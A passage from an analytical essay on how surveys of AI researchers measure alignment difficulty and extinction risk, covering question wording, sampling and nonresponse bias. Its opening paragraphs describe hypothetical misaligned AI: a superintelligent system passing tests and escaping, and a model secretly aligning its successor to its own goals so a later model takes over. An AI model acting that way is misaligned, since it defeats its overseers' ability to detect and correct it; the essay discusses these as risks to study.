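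Dickens describes two ways of failing at this level. In one, a company aligns a system that is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous, then builds a superintelligent one on which the old methods no longer work. A little tinkering would fix the methods, but the new system passes the tests and escapes before anyone can do it. In the other, the company knows how to align the system but skips the work because a competitor is close behind. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

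Hubinger doesn't expect developers to fail at a problem this easy. Part of his disagreement with Dickens may be about what "steam-engine problem" means. If it means a problem that takes a certain amount of effort, such a problem could easily allow only one attempt. If it means a problem that people solve by trial and error, then a problem that allows only one attempt belongs at a harder level, however little work it takes.

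The remaining question, whether people will survive their failures, is factual. Garriga-Alonso expects them to, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last and an aligned older model can help supervise it. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but he worries that a misaligned model could do lasting harm even if it can't take over the world, since companies will probably use it to design its successor. It could align the successor with its own goals and leave the takeover to a later model. People might then lose their last chance to correct the problem without noticing any accident.

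Researchers could also run out of time. Dearnaley thinks alignment is only somewhat harder than steam-engine safety, but he doubts that researchers will solve it before superintelligence arrives, which he assumes may happen in 5 to 20 years. He wants the field to grow more than twice as fast as it does now and, if possible, to gain some extra time.

### What the next step is worth

Olah saw the chart as a practical way to value advances in alignment research. As Martin describes it, each advance makes another level of difficulty survivable, so the most useful work goes a little beyond what the field can already do. People can use a distribution over levels to calculate what such an advance is worth to them.

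Here is an invented example with an optimist and a pessimist. The last two columns give the chance of success if the field can solve every problem up to and including that level.

| Level | Optimist's credence | Pessimist's credence | Success (optimist) | Success (pessimist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 35% | 2% | 35% | 2% |
| Steam engine | 35% | 8% | 70% | 10% |
| Apollo | 20% | 25% | 90% | 35% |
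| P versus NP | 7% | 35% | 97% | 70% |
| Impossible | 3% | 30% | – | – |

Suppose the field can now solve problems up to the steam-engine level. The optimist expects success with 70% probability and the pessimist with 10%, so they disagree widely about p(doom). If research extends what the field can solve to the Apollo level, the optimist's probability rises 20 percentage points to 90%, and the pessimist's rises 25 points to 35%. Both therefore have good reason to fund that research.

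The value of a step is the credence on the level it adds. The two people agree about this step because they give Apollo similar credence. They would disagree about the next step, to P versus NP, which is worth 7 points to the optimist and 35 to the pessimist. Whether an optimist and a pessimist can support the same research therefore depends on whether they give similar credence to the level it adds.

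The example assumes that people always use a solution once they have it. If they use it only 90% of the time, the step to Apollo is worth 18 points to the optimist and 22.5 to the pessimist, so the comparison hardly changes.

The assumption that new techniques leave any remaining faults visible matters much more. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that a technique that isn't good enough for the real problem can still make a system look aligned, and more useful to customers. Suppose that with today's techniques, faults would be visible at every level the field can't solve, and companies would stop in time in half of those cases. The optimist's chance of a good outcome is then 85% and the pessimist's 55%. If the new techniques solve the Apollo level but hide the faults at the harder ones, so that nobody stops, the optimist's chance rises to 90% and the pessimist's falls to 35%.

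## Checking the wording and the answer format

The labels on Olah's chart are visibly vague. The difficulty question in the AI Impacts survey also leaves respondents to fill in several details, though this is harder to notice because the question only asks how hard "this problem" is compared with other problems in AI. Small changes to similar questions have sometimes produced very different answers.

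### What the difficulty question leaves open

The question doesn't specify which AI systems to think about, what would count as a solution, which other problems to use for comparison, or who would do the work. A respondent could fill these gaps in at least two ways.

| Left open | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Chatbots of the next few years | Systems more capable than people at everything |
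| What counts as solved | The system nearly always does what its users want | It never does serious harm, even in situations nobody tested |
| Which other problems | The hardest in the field, such as proving new theorems | Those in a typical conference paper |
| Hard for whom | A company with thousands of engineers | The few researchers who already work on it |

A hypothetical machine translation researcher answering in October 2023 would tick "easier" on the first reading, because companies already sell chatbots that mostly do what people ask, while no system can reliably prove new theorems. On the second reading she would tick "much harder", though her opinion of alignment is the same. If every respondent shared that opinion and 57% used the second reading, 57% would rate alignment harder than other problems, even though respondents disagreed only about what the question meant.

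AI Impacts fills some of these gaps elsewhere in the survey. When it asks how soon AI will be able to do a task, it defines "feasible" as something that "one of the best resourced labs could implement" within a year if it chose to. The difficulty question has no such definition. AI Impacts also tests its questions by having people explain aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey. This should catch confusing wording, but it is less likely to catch gaps that respondents fill without noticing.

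Grace and colleagues report only one version of the difficulty question, so the survey can't show how much each gap matters. For some other questions, they gave different versions to randomly chosen groups.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

The three versions of the extinction question differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and period | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
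|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "Future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In both years the version about control had a higher mean than the general version that includes it. With the standard deviations from 2023 (23 points for the general version and 26 for the control version), the standard error of the difference between the two means is

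$$\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321} + \frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The actual difference is 3.2 points, which is probably too large to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that naming a particular route to disaster makes it easier to imagine. Another is that some respondents misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if people could not control advanced AI, which would reasonably get a higher answer.

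Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points and did not change the median. The small drop could be due to chance. It could also mean that respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century, or that they paid little attention to the limit.

AI Impacts treats the similar answers as a sign that its finding is robust. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether researchers dismiss the risk, since the median is at least 5% in every version. It is less reassuring for anyone tracking changes. The wording alone moved the median from 5% to 10% in 2023, as far as the general version's median moved between 2023 and 2024. (In 2024 the mean was 18.2% across all three versions and 18.3% for the general one, so the other two together must also have averaged about 18%.)

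All three versions mention extinction to the respondent, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey for framing its question this way. Portfolio describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else. But either result alone would give a reader a poor idea of what researchers think.

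### Two descriptions of full automation

AI Impacts has found a much larger effect in its questions about when machines will be able to do all human work. In one version, it asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, it asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. In both, it tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

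In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance of automating all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

The gap of 56 years is not a fluke of one survey. The dates were 2060 and 2164 in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023. Measured from the year of each survey, occupations were always roughly four times as far away as tasks:

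| Survey | Years until all tasks | Years until all occupations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents answer the question about occupations after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. They may choose a later date because they have just thought of the hardest case. Some may also associate occupations with physical work, or estimate when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction not to.

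The answer format also affects the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about tasks. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

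These results show roughly how much the answers to two similar questions can differ. Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast for tasks moved five years closer. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the forecast 55 years later, a change eleven times as large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier forecast, for tasks, is far more widely reported, so readers usually see only that one.

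Ratings of alignment are verbal and have no units, so they can't be off by a factor of four. Some changes of wording also make no difference, such as the extra example in the question about safety research. But the same group, asking the same kind of people, got a 56-year gap from two questions that its own researchers consider quite similar. Two reasonable questions about alignment could also get different answers, and a survey that asks only one of them wouldn't reveal the difference.

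### Percentages and odds

In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute got an even larger difference by changing how people gave their answers. It asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. In the other version, the institute first gave them some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is larger by a factor of

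$$\frac{1/20}{1/15{,}000{,}000} = 750{,}000$$

Grace and colleagues describe a similar gap, of nearly six orders of magnitude, in estimates of the existential risk from AI.

Both versions could have biased the answers. Asking for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who only means "unlikely" may write 5. The lightning example pushes answers toward lower probabilities, because anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than being killed by lightning has to choose an X above 300,000. The second version changed both the examples and the format, so comparing the two medians doesn't show which change mattered more.

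If researchers make the same mistake as the public, the 5% in AI Impacts' survey might stand for a far smaller number. Katja Grace doubts this, because a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, and if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% means. Grace accepts that some answers of 0% or 1% should probably be tiny fractions, but correcting them wouldn't change the median and would barely change the mean. If a fifth of respondents wrote 1% when they meant practically zero, the mean would be only 0.2 percentage points too high.

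She also argues that people who think about the subject a lot should come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but respondents who had done so gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This is weaker evidence, because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to keep thinking about it.

Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the odds version gives better answers. So there is no good reason to divide the researchers' estimates by 750,000. The experiment does suggest that when people with little practice in forecasting give a small probability, the number may be a poor measure of how small they think the risk is.

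This problem affects most answers to Carlsmith's difficulty premise less, because they fall near the middle of the range. His own 40%, or 1 in 2.5, is unlikely to become one in several million after a comparison with lightning. Small probabilities at the ends of a difficulty distribution are affected more. Someone who gives 3% to "impossible" may mean one chance in 33, or may just want to avoid writing zero.

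### Whether a predicted vote is a probability

In 2025, the institute asked its panel of AI experts to consider three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked them what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In its first account of the results, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics objected that the experts had predicted shares of a vote, not the probability of each scenario.

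Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. The second panelist's average forecast is

$$0.30 \times 100\% + 0.70 \times 0\% = 30\%$$

Both panelists can answer 30%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will lose, since the winner among three options needs at least a third of the vote, while the second gives it a 30% chance of winning. The second could also have answered 0%, the single most likely result. Readers can't turn the predicted share into a probability without knowing how each expert arrived at an answer.

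The institute asked about a later vote because no measurement could settle which of three loosely described futures has arrived, and a vote gives it something to score forecasts against. One of the report's authors argued that the results could still appear as probabilities, as long as the institute made clear that they were about which scenario fits best. If panelists expect near-unanimity and report their average forecast, the forecast share of votes comes close to a probability. But the question didn't require panelists to do either, and the institute changed its report. According to a comment on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the new wording is that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

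The same difficulty would affect a question about what share of experts will consider alignment solved, or hard, in 2030. A forecaster who expects half of them to say yes would answer 50%, and so would one who expects either all or none to say yes, with equal probability.

### What the same effects could do to a difficulty scale

Critics also objected to the panel's slowest scenario, in which AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected almost no progress had no lower option to choose. In reply, one author pointed out that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Even so, calling this much progress "slow" may have affected the answers by implying that faster progress is normal.

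Survey researchers have measured this kind of effect on everyday subjects. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. About 16% reported more than two and a half hours when most of the answer options were for short periods, compared with about 38% when most were for long periods. People seem to take the middle of a scale as typical and place themselves around it.

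Even obviously irrelevant numbers can influence people's answers. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

None of the published work on alignment difficulty described so far includes an experiment of this kind. Olah drew a chart and Martin wrote a list of levels, but neither gave different versions of the scale to different people. There is good reason to expect the scale to affect answers about alignment, but the effect could be large or negligible.

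The number of levels is probably the easiest influence to picture. People who divide 100% among several options tend to start from an equal split and adjust too little, which decision researchers call partition dependence. Suppose a person believes there is a 5% chance that alignment is impossible, but moves only halfway from the equal split towards that figure. With *n* levels, her answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{100\%}{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\%$$

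She would give "impossible" about 19% on a three-level scale, 12.5% on a five-level one and 7.5% on a ten-level one. Her opinion is the same each time, but a reader comparing the three answers would think she had become much more optimistic.

How a scale divides its middle matters for the same reason. Martin uses levels 4, 5 and 6 for different strengths of oversight, so an equal split over his ten levels puts 30% on oversight. If he had combined the three, an equal split over the resulting eight levels would put only 12.5% there.

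What people already know about a label can influence their answers. The Apollo programme was enormous, but it succeeded within a decade. Someone who expects alignment to need an effort on that scale might be less willing to choose a level called "nuclear fusion", after another huge project that hasn't yet produced a working power station. The label would change the expected outcome as well as the amount of work.

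A scale's end points can affect answers because many people avoid extremes. P versus NP is the second-hardest level on Olah's chart, so it can look like a fairly moderate choice for a pessimist, but it is the hardest level in Hubinger's four-level version. A cautious respondent might move from P versus NP to Apollo just because the scale no longer included "impossible".

AI Impacts' verbal scale, which has "as hard" in the middle and two options on each side, avoids some of these problems. But everyone who answered had first read Russell's argument that there is a serious problem, then rated how important the problem is and how valuable it is to work on. The published results don't show how hard people would have rated alignment without reading the argument.

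### Differences that survive a flawed wording

A badly worded question can still be useful for comparing groups. If a question's wording adds the same amount, *b*, to everyone's answer, the amount disappears when we subtract one group's average from another's:

$$(x_1 + b) - (x_2 + b) = x_1 - x_2$$

The same reasoning applies to one survey repeated over time. The forecasts for tasks and occupations have stayed decades apart, but both have moved earlier in every survey since 2022. The difference between the two questions can't easily explain why both dates moved in the same direction.

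The Forecasting Research Institute's debate between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI risk gives a more direct test, because the institute asked both groups about more than one kind of disaster. The concerned group's final median forecast was about 170 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe, but about 32 times for the death of more than 60% of humanity.

This defence only works if both groups understand the words in the same way. Suppose machine learning researchers and alignment specialists hold identical views, and that 20% of either group would answer "much harder" on the first reading in the table above and 70% on the second. If 30% of the machine learning researchers and 90% of the specialists take the second reading, the survey would find that

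$$0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 70\% = 35\%$$

of the machine learning researchers and

$$0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 70\% = 65\%$$

of the specialists consider alignment much harder than other problems. The 30-point gap would come entirely from how they read the question.

Carlsmith's reviewers were less likely to interpret terms differently, because they had all read a long report that defines them. Some of the report's wording is still open to interpretation, but it would take a very large misunderstanding to explain why Garfinkel gave the difficulty premise 15% and Soares gave it 90%.

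## Checking who was asked and who answered

Even if everyone understands a question the same way, the result depends on who answers it. Organisers start with a list of people they could reach, called the sampling frame. Only some of those people reply, and if their opinions differ from those of the people who don't, the result has nonresponse bias. Payments and reminders can reduce this bias, but they don't reach anyone who isn't on the list.

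### Whom the organisers could reach

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six venues in 2023, which could have changed the results just by reaching different people. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing respondents from the two original conferences with the rest. The two groups' forecasts for the automation of all tasks differed by about three months.

Pew Research Center (2025) listed authors and presenters from more conferences, 21 in all, but the 1,013 experts it surveyed between August and October 2024 all lived in the United States. This restriction may matter because opinion varies by region. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those with first degrees from Europe and North America.

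Pew weighted its parallel survey of the American public so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population. It couldn't do this for the experts because there are no definitive figures on who the country's AI experts are.

Both lists leave out people who build AI systems without publishing or presenting. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, and it's hard to tell which way this skews the answers. Researchers at those companies see the newest models first, and they include some of the most worried specialists, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI going well. The 2023 median estimate for the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, but this is little help because "industry" covers every company that employs a machine learning researcher.

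Career choice also affects who ends up on the list, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous may decide not to work on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this as a reason AI researchers might underestimate the danger, though their grasp of the technical challenges could push their estimates up.

A list of alignment researchers probably leaves out some people with very optimistic or very pessimistic views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he was optimistic, so a survey of working alignment researchers could now miss him. Someone who decides alignment is hopeless may also leave, perhaps to campaign for a halt to AI development. The people who remain mostly think alignment is a hard problem that still needs their work and is worth trying to solve.

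| Survey | Who could take part | Views it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Recent authors at six machine learning venues | Company researchers who no longer publish |
| Pew, 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who live in the US | Researchers in other countries |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Anyone who considered themselves an alignment researcher and saw the call | People who left because they find alignment easy or hopeless |
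| Summit, 2026 | Invited leaders of work on existential risk | People who think the risk is too small to work on |

### The argument over the Summit's guest list

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security has the narrowest sampling frame of the four, and its organisers warned that respondents had probably already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work. Critics thought the problem went further. One wrote that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a single cluster of ideas, close to effective altruism, that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that the organisers had recommended memos by the cluster's central members, polled the guests, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

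An organiser replied that an event about existential risk would naturally select for people with such views, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers began ranking them by attendees' votes, and many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them. The organiser also pointed out that the published answers show a wide range of views.

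The spread of answers, from 5% to 95%, is a better defence of the memos than of the choice of guests. It shows that the guests disagreed with one another, but people who weren't there might still have answered differently on average.

It isn't obvious that they would have been less worried. Another critic listed five groups outside the main cluster, including MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI and academic machine learning researchers. (One attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.) MIRI and Pause AI are usually more pessimistic than the Summit's guests, and academic researchers are usually less so. Suppose the guests do represent 30% of the field. Their mean estimate of the risk was 34%, so if the other 70% had a mean of 10%, the mean for the whole field would be

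$$0.3 \times 34\% + 0.7 \times 10\% \approx 17\%$$

With a mean of 60% among the others, it would be 52%. The Summit's figures are useful for learning what its guests think, but they can't support a claim about the whole field.

### Who replied to AI Impacts

The response rate for the AI Impacts survey was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. These rates are ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

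A survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased. When Katja Grace posted a summary of the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter lilly argued that a 15% response rate was too low to show what AI researchers in general think about risk. Researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently. Some leading medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%.

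The reason for such rules is easy to see with numbers. Suppose 57% of the people who reply to a survey rate alignment harder than other problems, but only 37% of those who don't reply would. If 60% of the people invited reply, the true share is

$$0.60 \times 57\% + 0.40 \times 37\% = 49\%$$

At a response rate of 15%, the same difference of opinion would put the true share at 40%. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply in 2023, the share of invited researchers who think alignment is harder could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

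lilly suggested writing to fewer people and offering each of them $100 instead of $50. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". She also asked why lilly believed that many AI researchers are unconcerned, and whether the source of that belief was less biased than the survey. lilly's impression came from conversations with two computer science professors. Their friends and colleagues aren't a random sample either.

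Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias by using public information to compare random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Differences like these matter only if the groups also disagree about alignment, and even a large disagreement can have a small effect. Suppose, for example, that 20% of respondents work in industry and are 20 percentage points less likely than everyone else to rate alignment harder. If the overall share is 57%, it would be 41% in industry and 61% elsewhere. With the largest imbalance that Grace and colleagues found, people in industry would make up about 33% of those who didn't reply, so the true share among everyone invited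 would be about 55%, two points lower than the survey result.

Their comparison can't rule out that researchers' opinions directly affected whether they replied, because nobody can look up a researcher's views on alignment the way they can look up citations. Two researchers with the same job, country and publication record may hold opposite views, and only the worried one may bother to reply.

### How far selection could move the 57%

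Let *r* be the number of times more likely a person who rates alignment "harder" or "much harder" is to reply than a person who doesn't. The true share *p* then follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{r} \times \frac{0.57}{0.43}$$

The last two columns of the table show the response rates that each value of *r* would require, given that 15% of people replied overall.

| *r* | True share who rate alignment harder | Their response rate | Everyone else's response rate |
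|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 40% | 21% | 11% |
| 3 | 31% | 28% | 9% |

The majority disappears once *r* reaches about 1.33, so modest selection would make "most researchers think alignment is harder" false. If people who rate alignment harder were instead less likely to reply, by the same factor of 1.5, their true share would be about 67%.

It is much safer to claim only that, among everyone invited, people who think alignment is harder than other problems outnumber those who think it is easier. Just 13% of respondents rated it easier, so the two groups could be equal in size only if people who think it harder were more than four times as likely to reply as people who think it easier.

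Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to lilly with a similar calculation for the risk of extinction. He thought a factor of three, or even two, was implausibly large. The largest differences AI Impacts had found between visible groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5, and he expected the effect of opinion to be no bigger. Because the invitation didn't mention risk, people also had little reason to base their decision to reply on their views about it.

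He also argued that a twofold effect would raise what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that many factors can't all have large, independent effects on the same outcome. Whether someone answers an email depends on many things, such as how busy they are, whether they want $50 and whether they like surveys. If something as remote as an opinion about AI risk doubled the response rate, many equally remote traits should have large effects too.

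The best remaining reason to suspect a strong effect is that some people recognised the survey. The emails contained links to earlier AI Impacts surveys, which had attracted a lot of publicity for their results on extinction. But this would have to affect a large part of the list to matter much. Suppose a fifth of the people invited recognised the survey, and that within this fifth 30% of those who think alignment is harder replied, compared with 10% of the others. Everyone else replied at the same 15% rate whatever they thought. The overall rates would be

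$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 18\%$$

for those who think alignment is harder and

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 14\%$$

for the rest. A threefold effect among the people who recognised the survey shrinks to a factor of about 1.3 overall, and the true share would be about 51%.

Christiano's argument is convincing against very large effects, but the factor of 1.5 that he found plausible would still turn the majority into a minority of 47%. He thought a bigger problem was that most respondents hadn't thought very seriously about the subject, which a perfect response rate wouldn't fix.

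He also pointed out that nonresponse does less harm to comparisons between questions or between years. Comparisons between years have this advantage only if selection stays about the same. If exactly half of all researchers rated alignment harder in two surveys, but *r* rose from 1.2 to 1.5, the published share would rise from 55% to 60%. The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, so *r* could have risen, though a lower response rate doesn't necessarily mean stronger selection.

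### When people choose the subject

Selection can be far stronger when people know what they are signing up for. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares of MIRI, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the attendees, 129 answered a short survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. The results cover the 89 people whose responses the researchers could match, only eight of whom were faculty or academic researchers.

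Before the event, the audience's median answer to the extinction question was near 50%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with Greg Kestin, the event's moderator, lists self-selection as one of several likely reasons for the gap.

The others could also be large. The Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who puts the risk at 50% in that case and 10% if governments step in, and who thinks both equally likely, would answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% to AI Impacts. The answer bands may have mattered too. The median fell in the middle one of seven, labelled "roughly a coin flip", which an unsure person might choose anyway. Kestin and Soares also mention the different populations and the advances in AI during the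 two years between the surveys.

Another question in the same survey allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. The question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024.

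We can run the earlier calculation backwards to see how much selection this would take. If the audience came from a population like the American voters, people who agreed with the statement must have been about six times as likely to be in the sample as people who didn't, and if it came from one like the undergraduates, about 20 times as likely. Real changes in opinion since those polls probably explain some of the difference. Even so, these factors are well above the two or three that Christiano found implausible for an emailed survey with a vague invitation, which suggests that AI Impacts avoided a lot of selection by keeping its invitation vague.

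### Whether knowledge produces concern

Machine learning researchers generally know less about alignment than specialists do, and they worry less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether the two are connected. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. He also emailed about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn connections, and researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship supported the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

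Respondents rated how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea behind Stuart Russell's warning that capable systems tend to gather resources and keep themselves running. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

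Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If he is right, the answers of researchers who have never met the main arguments should count for less, and more of them would probably rate alignment as hard if they studied it. But the causation could run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, while people who find the subject silly may never learn what instrumental convergence means. In that case, the specialists' concern partly reflects who chose to become a specialist. Grace and colleagues raise the same problem with their own survey, in which people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%.

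(Another table in Grace and colleagues' paper shows a much bigger difference, but readers shouldn't rely on it. It has 71% of the people who had thought more about the issue giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The next table puts the median for that outcome at 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%.)

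The link in Field's survey is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The safety researchers could have produced nearly all of it. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's on a five-point scale. Field reports a standard deviation of 1.19 for that statement. If we assume that they were also 2.4 points more familiar with the idea, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, this difference between professions would on its own give a correlation of

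$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.91 \times 2.4 \times (-1.7)}{1.3 \times 1.19} \approx -0.22$$

There might then be almost no link among the academics and engineers, who made up most of the sample. Only about ten people were safety researchers, and most of them had joined an AI safety fellowship, so they were probably already concerned when they answered.

Field tried a small experiment that could separate the two explanations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, then asked for their opinions again. Three were warnings about technology, including the Russell passage that AI Impacts uses, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each reading, and a few minutes with one text can't teach someone a field. The result is weak evidence that Russell's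 passage doesn't greatly change the answers of people who read it in the AI Impacts survey.

The Harvard audience responded more strongly to about an hour of talk and discussion. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This suggests that hearing the arguments can make newcomers more concerned, but there was no comparison group, Soares was arguing for one side, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

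Before the talk, however, the newcomers in the audience were about as worried as the people who knew the subject well. Self-selection could explain this even if knowledge and concern are linked. An expert might attend out of professional interest, whereas someone who knew little about AI risk and wasn't worried about it would probably have stayed at home. The newcomers who came would then be unusually worried for people who knew so little.

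A stronger test would be to offer a long course on alignment to randomly chosen machine learning researchers, and to ask them and a comparison group, before and after the course, how hard they think the problem is. Without such a test, it remains unclear how much of the difference between specialists' and other researchers' views comes from what the specialists have learned and how much from what they already believed when they chose the work.

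## Checking whether the numbers last

Even an estimate based on a clear question and a fair sample can be out of date by the time someone quotes it. Several well-known figures for AI risk have changed a lot within a year or two, and only some of those changes reflect a new view of how hard alignment is.

### Four reasons for a different number

Suppose respondents in one survey give a mean probability of 40% that alignment is very hard, and respondents in a survey two years later give 50%. People may have seen new evidence about difficulty, such as a training method that failed, or changed their minds about something else that affects their answer, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive. The second survey may have reached different people. Or the same people may have answered differently because their answers vary from day to day.

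Two surveys of the same field from around 2021 show how much the choice of respondents and questions can matter. Bensinger's 44 respondents gave a mean of 40% on his intentions question. The other survey's 75 respondents, drawn from an overlapping set of organisations, gave a mean of 23% for any existential catastrophe due to AI. That mean should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the question also covered misuse. Of the respondents who named an employer, five of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other. Those five gave a mean of 80%, but leaving them out only lowers Bensinger's mean to 35%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer format, because the other survey offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. If these had been two waves of one survey, opinion would have seemed to shift by 17 points, even if nobody had changed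 their mind.

AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each survey, so we can't tell from a rise in its median whether individual researchers became more worried. Random noise in individual answers mostly averages out in a survey this large, but not in one named person's estimate. If each of 1,000 answers is off by about 10 points at random, the mean is off by only about 0.3.

A panel asks the same people again, which rules out a change of respondents except where people drop out. Asking them twice within a week or so, before much can happen, measures the noise. If a typical answer has a random error of σ, then

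$$\text{Var(observed change)} = \text{Var(real change)} + 2\sigma^2$$

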